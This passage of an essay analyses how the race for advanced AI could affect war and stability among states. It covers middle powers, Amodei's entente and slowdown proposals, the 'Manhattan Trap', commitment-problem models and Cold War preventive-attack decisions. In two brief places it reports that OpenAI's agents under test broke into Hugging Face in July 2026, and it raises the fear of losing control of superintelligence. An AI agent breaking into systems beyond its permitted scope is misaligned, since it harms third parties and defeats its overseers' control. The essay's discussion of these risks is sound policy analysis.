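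*Middle powers*, states below great-power rank that still have considerable wealth, technology or diplomatic influence, could also help as go-betweens. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a 2026 commentary in India's Tribune, discusses a planned channel for Washington and Beijing to report AI incidents to each other. It argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two leading powers settle those terms.

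Drafting definitions takes expertise more than computing power, so it is within reach of many countries. Mediating a dispute would be harder. Wayman's example of successful mediation is Henry Kissinger's diplomacy in the Middle East, but Kissinger could offer American aid and arms to governments that made concessions. A middle power has much less to offer Washington or Beijing. It could still supply inspectors whom each side trusted more than the other's.

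The Tribune also warns that talks between the two leaders could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. It adds that their competition for markets may prevent this, since each has a reason to court countries such as India. Middle powers have the most influence when Washington and Beijing compete for their support, so an agreement that made war between the two less likely might also leave other countries with less say over AI. A middle power might then have to choose between preventing a carve-up and preventing a war.

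### Whether the danger spreads too

The same objection arose over nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasted traditional theory, which favoured several powers, with arms-control theory, which treated each new nuclear state as a threat to stability. Deutsch and Singer wanted more independent powers without more nuclear arsenals. They thought a move to several powers could gain time if governments managed to slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons.

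In the 1960s Japan and West Germany could grow rich and influential without building nuclear weapons. Gaining influence without acquiring a dangerous technology is harder with AI. A state that wants to check the AI leaders needs advanced AI of its own, or at least access to it, and a system that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. If each AI-capable state had an independent 3 per cent chance of a disastrous accident or theft each year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 6 per cent with two such states and 14 per cent with five. More states might also compete to release systems sooner, though models of AI races give conflicting results on this.

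These figures assume that every state is equally careful and that newcomers do nothing to reduce the risk from the leaders, and either assumption could be wrong. A leading company in a leading country can also lose control of its systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other capable states might detect such failures sooner or build better defences. Building several systems independently makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but also that at least one is dangerous. The added danger matters more if a single dangerous system can do irreparable harm.

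How the technology spreads also matters. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives every government some of the leader's capability, but it gives criminals and terrorists the same. A joint project by a few governments would be safer in that respect, because it could keep its model secret and would add one new developer instead of dozens. But the governments would have to agree on how to control it, which makes pooling difficult.

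### Influence without frontier computing power

Most middle powers cannot train the most advanced systems, so a coalition of them would not be a pole, but it could still affect the balance of power. The two leaders had 61 per cent of the world's AI talent in 2025, according to the Asia Research Institute, leaving 39 per cent elsewhere. Some smaller countries also control supplies that the leaders need. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea produce many of those chips.

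Control over the supply of chips or chipmaking machines lets a country delay an AI leader, but using it can also harm the country that does so. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China after American pressure, but would find it much harder to restrict sales to American companies or their suppliers. A threat to withhold chips or machines also weakens once the target has had time to build replacements, so this kind of influence is much more useful early in the transition than later.

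A coalition would also have to resist buck-passing, since each member of a costly AI project could hope that the others would pay. The economist Quah, writing in 2026 about international order rather than AI, doubts that middle powers can rebuild what the great powers have abandoned. He thinks relying on them repeats the structural flaw that caused the breakdown.

Middle powers do not yet act as one group on AI. Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not join a September 2026 declaration in which leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for control of frontier AI. The Tribune notes that India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, but not WAICO, China's international AI organisation. Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands are American allies. If the countries with the most to contribute pooled their chips, talent and money,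 they might strengthen the American bloc instead of forming a third force between Washington and Beijing.

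## The case for one leading bloc

Some writers would welcome a stronger American bloc, because they think the transition would be safest with one side well ahead. Their case draws on *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that an international order works best when one dominant state, the hegemon, upholds it. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression lasted so long because Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend in a crisis, while the United States could but would not. Other scholars extended the idea from trade and finance to war.

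### Why a clear lead might prevent war

William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), traced great-power wars to rivalry over who leads the international system and to mistakes about who is stronger. When one state is far ahead, no other state can hope to lead, and everyone can see who would win a war. He thought the American lead after the Cold War was unusually secure because it covered economic, military and technological strength, whereas nineteenth-century Britain had the strongest navy but a small army. Geography also helped, because any state in Europe or Asia that armed itself to match the United States would alarm its neighbours first.

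This account describes a lead that already exists. The United States became the only superpower in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed, so it did not have to gain its lead over a rival that could still fight. A bloc that wanted the same position in AI would have to gain it while China still had its army and nuclear weapons.

John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), asked why weaker states would accept a leader. A state that comes out of a major war far ahead can coerce the others, but that takes resources and invites resistance. It can instead join institutions that limit its freedom and give weaker states a say, in return for their cooperation. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, with NATO and the new international financial institutions. American democracy made the country's promise to accept limits more believable, because allied governments could follow policy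 debates in Washington and lobby to change decisions.

But this bargain reassured only allies such as Britain, West Germany and Japan, while the Soviet Union faced containment. Ikenberry's argument can explain why American allies might accept American leadership in AI, but not why China would.

### From chips to an offer

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument about AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually prefer the same offer to competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991",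 a lasting version of the democracies' position at the end of the Cold War.

By September 2026, Amodei had come to want the lead mainly to give safety work more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work was falling behind. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei also believed democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. A wider lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown.

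The plan begins with chips, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts the American lead at several months or more. It argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs) could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. After that the lead should partly sustain itself, since more computing power allows more experiments, and better models help build their successors. But the measures may take too long. Kumari writes that Amodei expects such measures to widen the lead over three to five years, while Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028.

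If the coalition is 18 months ahead and its rival keeps working at full speed, the coalition could stop for 18 months before the rival caught up, or work at half speed for 36 months. Either way, it would gain 18 months for safety research and end with no lead. A coalition that uses its lead for safety therefore can't also rely on it for military superiority, so Amodei's aims of 2024 and 2026 conflict. This calculation underestimates the time gained if the rival advances partly by copying, as Anthropic says Chinese companies do, because a slower leader would give it less to copy.

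The coalition would also have to use the time well. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. That is a reason to worry about Chinese developers, but it does not show that a wide lead would make American developers careful. American developers were already ahead in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also race each other, which is why Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, with government support. President Trump, however, opposes slowing down.

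The last step is an offer to rivals. Anthropic believes talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Amodei's possible agreements range from a ban on particular uses, such as making biological weapons, to a full pause, with shared testing and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself in between. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports Scott Bessent's claim that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. This claim gives some support to the idea that strength brings rivals to negotiate, but the talks he described were about keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, which both governments would want whoever was leading.

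Evidence from the Cold War is mixed. The Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. It accepted limits on those missiles only in 1972, after it had caught up.

### A project with several owners

Allies might want more than a promised share of the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies develop superintelligence together, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. But in 1946 Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which went on to build its own bomb. Junior partners in an AI project might therefore ask for copies of the model or for data centres on their own soil, though each extra copy would give rivals another opportunity to steal the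 model.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to build the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, though the proposal does not cover how to make this politically possible. If China joined, the plan would no longer depend on one bloc outpacing another. Otherwise, one bloc would be imposing the ban on the other, and someone would have to enforce it.

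### Objections from unipolar theory

Waltz (2000) expected unipolarity to be the least durable arrangement of power. A dominant state tends to take on too many tasks abroad and so weakens itself. Even if it behaves moderately, other states worry about what it will do later and build up against it. This objection concerns how long a lead lasts, not whether it leads to war. A coalition could accept Waltz's point if it needed its lead only for the few years in which it made its systems safe, but not if it hoped to keep it permanently.

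Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) looked instead at the wars that a single great power fights against weaker states. A state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and its efforts give the great power a reason to attack. By then, the United States had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. By Monteiro's count, great powers spent 59 per cent of their years at war under unipolarity, 16 per cent under bipolarity and 18 per cent under multipolarity.

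The unipolar figure covers one country over two decades, so it may reflect American choices as much as the structure of the international system. It also doesn't contradict Wohlforth's claim about war between great powers. But countries that refuse to join the proposed entente would resemble the states Monteiro describes. If they sought their own advanced AI for protection, the coalition would have to decide whether to stop them by force.

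### Whether anyone could win

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente strategy assumes AGI's builders could control it, which nobody has shown. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. Tegmark therefore called the contest a "suicide race". He proposed that Washington and Beijing each set binding safety standards for their own companies, which would allow useful AI for particular tasks but block systems that nobody could control. Each government would have a selfish reason to do this, since neither wants to lose power to a machine.

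Amodei partly concedes the opposing argument in his 2026 essay, where he calls for a slowdown and treats loss of control as a serious danger. He still believes developers can solve the problem if they have time. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much safety research can achieve in a year or two, which no historical case can settle.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argue that these same assumptions make the race a mistake. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Their argument about war runs as follows:

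1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. For this to be true, its capabilities must arrive in a sudden leap, since otherwise rivals could keep up. It must also be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, since otherwise rivals could still deter its owner.
2. Governments understand this, and they care above all about survival.
3. A government that sees a rival nearing superintelligence therefore sees a threat to its survival. It has to act before the rival finishes, because afterwards it would have no deterrent left.
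4. It could try to steal the technology, which would erase the leader's advantage. If theft failed, it would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones.
5. The leader escapes this danger only if its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence means, do not know how far the project has got, or expect to win the race themselves.
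6. None of these conditions helps the leader. Rivals who do not grasp the stakes are not racing, so there is no race to win. A project of this size is hard to hide, because others can observe its data centres, energy use and suppliers. And rivals will expect to win only if the race is close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

This is central to the 2026 plan, because a lead long enough to allow a safe slowdown is also long enough to frighten China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the same point about Amodei's essay, writing that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that Beijing might respond by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American effort.

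The argument is weakest at the fourth step. A state that bombed American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, which threatens its survival as surely as superintelligence does. Katzke and Futerman answer that both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so a limited attack might stay limited. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. But players in a game don't risk their own cities, and a real government would first have to be confident that its rival was about to succeed. The sixth step also has a gap, because a government might race so that it can finish before its rivals grasp the stakes.

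Even a leader that avoided war would face two more dangers. A leap sudden enough to outpace every other military would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and racing would draw effort away from that work. The few people in charge of a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it at home, which would make a coup much easier. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei addressed this danger in January 2026 by arguing that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The rule is sensible, but Katzke and Futerman worry that nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

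A government might race to build superintelligence even if it could lose control of it. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

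Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one-ninth (about 11 per cent). This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could support an agreement.

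The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which the paper sets at 2. If it were 9, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival before holding back. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Much of the dispute over the entente is about this value. Someone who looks forward to an eternal 1991 probably puts it above 10, while someone who expects war, loss of control or a coup puts it near zero.

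Inspection may also be harder than they suggest. Satellites can find a large data centre, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

### Replies, and Beijing's answer

Defenders of a democratic lead can reject the first premise. Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest, with no finish line at which one side wins for good. If advantages accumulate gradually, China has less reason to attack at any particular moment. Katzke and Futerman would largely agree, since they distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. But Anthropic also expects computing power to compound into a durable lead, and says that a government could deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Chinese planners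 who believed this might not be reassured by the absence of a finish line.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. More computing power can run more AI researchers and workers. On this view, a slowdown would use up little of the advantage, so the US could gain time with less risk of losing its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now makes a similar argument, that the advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

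Parrack considers a case in which China pools its computing power but the United States cannot. If four American companies each held a quarter of the American total, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project. Even a secure lead in computing power would not remove China's fear of what the United States might do with it.

China's leaders object to any club that sets the terms for others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's 2026 essay the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The charge of exclusion is partly unfair,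 since Amodei's plan includes talks with China. But Anthropic wants to secure the lead before those talks, so the plan would leave China negotiating from a weaker position.

China can also retaliate against the plan. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington is cautious about tougher measures because it fears new Chinese limits on rare earths, which are used in guided missiles and drones.

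According to Kumari, Amodei thinks an agreement should either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheater an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on particular uses is therefore much easier to reach than a general slowdown. For anything broader, China would need its own reasons to be careful. The New Indian Express cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end the sprint, but convincing it that a catastrophe would do serious harm does. Sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing might therefore improve safety more than another round of export controls.

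### Tight and loose blocs

*Entente* was also the name for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. A leading bloc's behavior in a crisis would depend partly on how firmly its members commit to one another. Glenn Snyder, in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), argued that every ally fears both abandonment and *entrapment* in a partner's war, the danger behind chain-ganging. A firmer commitment eases the fear of abandonment but makes entrapment more likely.

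In a tight bloc, members promise in advance to fight together and plan accordingly. Opponents know whom they would face, which makes deterrence simpler, but one member's quarrel can draw all of them into war. A loose bloc lets members stay out or act as go-betweens, but an opponent may gamble that they will.

Europe had both kinds of commitment in 1914. France and Russia had agreed in the 1890s that both would mobilise if Germany did. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. Britain's commitment was loose. Britain had held military talks with France and divided naval duties with it, but had stated in writing that none of this obliged it to fight. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, feared that a firm promise would encourage France and Russia to take risks, so he left Germany unsure whether Britain would fight.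 Italy, formally an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, declared itself neutral and joined the other side the following year.

A clear British promise to fight might have deterred Germany in 1914, as Bethmann Hollweg's late efforts to avert war suggest, or it might have made Russia bolder. An AI bloc would face a similar choice over Taiwan. If every member promised to defend the island's chip factories, China would know that attacking them meant fighting the whole bloc, but a local clash could also draw every member into war. If members did not commit themselves in advance, the Netherlands or South Korea could help to mediate, but China might conclude that the United States would fight alone.

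Unlike Germany in 1914, a leader with far better AI than its allies might stop needing them once it had their chips and machines, and its earlier promises would then be less reliable. Allies that foresaw this would have good reason to ask for a share in controlling the AI systems early, while the leader still depended on their supplies.

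## The case that shifts in power matter more than the number of powers

Both rivals and allies of a leading AI state would have to wonder how it will behave once it is stronger. Some theorists think this kind of worry explains great-power wars better than the number of powers does. Europe had several great powers in both 1890 and 1914, so their number cannot explain why war came in 1914 and not in 1890. But between those years Russia grew quickly, and Germany began to fear it.

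### Overtaking

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski set out *power transition theory* in *World Politics* (1958). He thought that a dominant state writes most of the rules of diplomacy and trade, and that other states are either content or discontented with them. A discontented state that is much weaker than the leader can do little to change the rules. Organski thought the danger was greatest when such a state had grown about as strong as the leader, whereas Mearsheimer credited equality with keeping the peace.

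Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of leading powers over periods of about twenty years, from the late nineteenth century to 1975, and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the other's national output. None of the four unequal pairs went to war, and nor did any of the six equal pairs in which neither state was overtaking the other. Of the ten pairs in which one state was overtaking the other, only five went to war. The sample of twenty observations is also very small.

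The best-known peaceful shift in power came in the late nineteenth century, when the American economy overtook Britain's. Organski argued that it stayed peaceful because the United States was broadly content with the order Britain had built. That may be true, but it is easy to call a rising state content just because it did not fight. Applying the theory to China requires measuring its discontent before knowing whether it will fight, and the evidence is mixed, since China has prospered under the existing trade rules but has also objected to American leadership in AI.

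Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), explained why discontent builds up. The winners of one great war settle borders, rules and prestige to suit themselves, but states then grow at different rates, so the settlement matches the distribution of power less and less. Gilpin thought the leader could respond by giving up some commitments, finding allies or making concessions. The leader could also attack the rising state while it still had the advantage, so either side might start the war.

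### The fear of decline

Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), blamed major wars mostly on declining states. A rising state has good reason to wait, while one that expects a deep and unavoidable decline has a motive to start a preventive war. Copeland thought the danger was greatest when the declining state has the better army but its rival has more of what produces strength later, such as people, land and industry. In 1914 Germany had probably the best army in Europe. Russia had more than twice Germany's population and was carrying out an army programme due to be completed in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said in 1912 that if war was unavoidable, the sooner it came the better.

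Copeland thought the number of powers also mattered. Among several powers, a declining state needs clear military superiority before it attacks, because even a victory could leave it too exhausted to face the others. With only two powers, that risk is absent, so a declining state may attack when it is merely equal to its rival, or even somewhat weaker. Copeland supported this with Cold War crises and with ancient and early modern wars between pairs of powers. If he is right, a fast change in AI capability would be more dangerous in a world led only by the United States and China than in a world of five comparable powers.

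The Second World War is hard to reconcile with theories that rising states keep the peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war. Copeland argued that Germany's leaders feared the Soviet Union's long-term potential. Japan had grown for decades, but by late 1941 it faced an American oil embargo and a huge American shipbuilding programme, so it could expect to be weaker within two years. A state can be rising on one measure and declining on another. Allowing for this lets such theories explain both cases, but it also makes them hard to refute, because almost any government that starts a war can find something it was about to lose.

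### Why the two sides do not make a deal

A declining state's fear does not explain why it fights instead of bargaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

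Fearon identified two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which both would like a deal but at least one would have reason to break it later, and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon treated preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state would promise moderation to avoid being attacked, but it will want better terms once it is stronger.

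Two governments can agree completely about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and still fight. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept after its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Fearon used 1914 as an illustration. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which Austria-Hungary saw as a threat to its survival. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have enforced the promise. Fearon did not think this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to take the risk.

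### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two states compete over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability *q*, and a war in the second period with the lower probability *q′*. It loses *c* by fighting, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. If it attacks at once, its expected payoff is 2*q* − *c*.

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state will offer only just enough to avoid a war, which is *q′* − *c*. The declining state therefore attacks if

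2q − c > 1 + q′ − c

Let *q* be 0.7 and *c* be 0.05, so that attacking is worth 1.35. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, waiting is worth 1.45, so it waits. If its chance will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth only 1.05, so it attacks even though the rising state has offered it everything available today. The state attacks whenever its chance will fall below 0.4.

Adding a third period shows the effect of speed. Waiting is now worth 1 plus what the state could get by fighting in the second period.

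| Chance of winning in each period | Value of attacking at once | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.45 | wait |
| 0.7, 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.05 | attack |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.05 | 1.55 | attack |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.05 | 1.95 | attack |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.05 | 2.15 | wait |

In all three of the longer cases, the state ends with a 0.3 chance of winning. It attacks whether the fall comes all at once or in two equal steps. It waits if the fall starts slowly, because in the second period it is still strong enough to insist on most of the prize. States tolerate smaller early losses when the future is longer, because a war decides more prizes. With *q* at 0.7, a state tolerates a first fall of up to 30 points when there are two periods, but only 15 points when there are three.

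These results depend on several assumptions:

- Both governments know the odds and agree on them.
- The rising state cannot bind itself to share the later prizes.
- The declining state cannot slow its rival by any means short of war.
- Victory settles the matter for good.

The last assumption is doubtful. Organski and Kugler found that within fifteen to twenty years, the losers of major wars usually regained the position they could have expected without the war. If victory only delays a rival, war is worth less than calculated. An attack on data centres might delay a rival even less than a conventional victory would, although a short delay could be enough for an attacker close to a decisive advantage.

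The cost of war, *c*, cancels out of the inequality, even though a costlier war should be less tempting. The declining state loses *c* either way, because it pays the cost if it fights now and its rival can offer that much less if it waits. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model in which war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake from then on. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, attacking becomes worthwhile when the fall is more than about 11 percentage points. The fall has to exceed about 33 points if war destroys a quarter, and no fall is large enough if it destroys half.

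Powell's formula assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one fought now. On that assumption, it seems to rule out preventive war between the United States and China, because a nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what they care about. The weaker state could accept being overtaken, because the stronger one would still make concessions to avoid war. But if AI let one state disarm the other with little destruction, that state would have no reason to concede anything. A government with an even chance of winning a war that destroyed 60 per cent of what was at stake could then expect a fifth of it by fighting now, and nothing by waiting.

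Fearon himself doubts that AI will have this effect. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders may still act on a false belief that such a strike is possible.

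### Sudden and gradual gains from AI

An AI breakthrough that changed the military balance within months would resemble the case in the second row of the table. The rising state would have almost no time to offer concessions before it became strong enough to stop making them. If the same advantage built up over ten years, the rival state could keep bargaining during that time, adopt the technology itself, or discover that the advantage was smaller than it feared.

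In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through many small steps, and reach some fields much earlier than others. In his view, scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will still have to make things. He also finds that Chinese experts do not, for now, see a moment of deep strategic disadvantage approaching. But he concedes that leaders who expected a sudden change might act rashly even if the technology develops gradually.

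His colleagues at RAND studied the risk of war directly. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with a working paper in 2025, and RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four things they thought would matter:

- what kind of power shift leaders expect
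- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway

They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence, is more pessimistic and attributes most of the danger to commitment problems. Neither forecast can be tested yet, because no state has come close to a monopoly on AGI.

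RAND's most surprising finding is that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Katzke and Futerman expected the state that was behind to strike. But a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might be able to use it to attack with fewer losses. Its position would be roughly that of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. If this is right, the danger of war would continue after one state won the race, because the winner would have to decide whether to attack the state in second place.

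Gaining territory or other assets can also shift power suddenly, as a laboratory breakthrough can. Powell considered disputes over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession now leaves the other side better placed to demand more later. Small concessions with small effects need not lead to war. The danger comes when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or river crossing, sharply changes the odds of winning. Taiwan's chip factories might be that kind of asset. Selling China a few thousand more chips would shift the balance slightly, while control of the island's most advanced factories, if they survived the fighting, could shift it a great deal.

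One possible remedy for the commitment problem is for a rising state to give away some of its new strength. Fearon noted that it can have an incentive to do so, because it may avoid an attack. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. For AI, the equivalent would be sharing computing power or access to the best models, or agreeing to limit one's own. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI would not have the same effect, because cheap medicines would make a rival better off without changing who would win a war. Washington would find it so hard to share a model because doing so would change who would win.

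Making an attack less likely to succeed is easier to imagine. Clark quotes the RAND study's advice to build dispersed and hardened data centres, so that no small group of sites is vital. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) centre their plan on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In the two-period example, lowering the attacker's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 removes the motive for war, however far its chances will fall later. But dispersed and hidden data centres are harder for inspectors to count, so a state that protects itself this way makes an agreement to slow down harder to verify.

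### Ambiguity or speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues against slowing AI development to avoid sudden change. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Progress in AI is harder to track than missile numbers because it lies in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten the period before AGI, and that AGI might then help governments forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

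Kreps supports speed only if governments and leading companies can see roughly how far the others have got, through published tests and evidence of computing and energy use. She accepts that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secret, and suggests small, verifiable steps. A fast race in secret would bring sudden change that alarms everyone else, without the shared knowledge that she thinks would calm them.

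Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and notes that they once held some models back for many months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human understands what is happening. He also expects that a government would be strongly tempted to strike first if it believed a rival would soon neutralise its nuclear forces. AI could change the strategic position in weeks, he says, which would leave rivals far less time to learn deterrence than the superpowers had.

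Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps expects full AGI in fifteen to thirty years. The murky period would then be very long, and shortening it would be valuable. Brundage wrote that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of the murky period is left to shorten, and there is very little time to prepare.

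They are also trying to solve different problems. Kreps's remedy deals with private information, so it should help to prevent a war that begins with a mistake, but it does much less for a commitment problem. A government that could see clearly that its rival was six months from a decisive advantage would have more reason to attack than one that was unsure. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, so some ambiguity may hold leaders back. Openness is safest when it reveals something reassuring, for instance that the leading power is only slightly ahead or is keeping to an agreed limit. This favours Brundage's position on speed, though his proposals for common safety standards depend on the kind of verification that Kreps wants.

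### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar choice whenever a rival was about to acquire nuclear weapons. A first bomb can abruptly change the military balance between two states, and governments usually have some warning, so under the theory we would expect preventive attacks. Governments have often considered such attacks but mostly decided against them.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and some officers and public figures urged it to use or threaten force before the Soviet Union built a bomb. President Truman's government did not. In mid-1948 it had only about fifty bombs, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. It also thought it had more time than it did. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. NSC-68, the government's main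 strategy paper of 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it.

In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action to limit China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack on its facilities. China carried out its first test the following month. American analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance, since the United States would remain far stronger.

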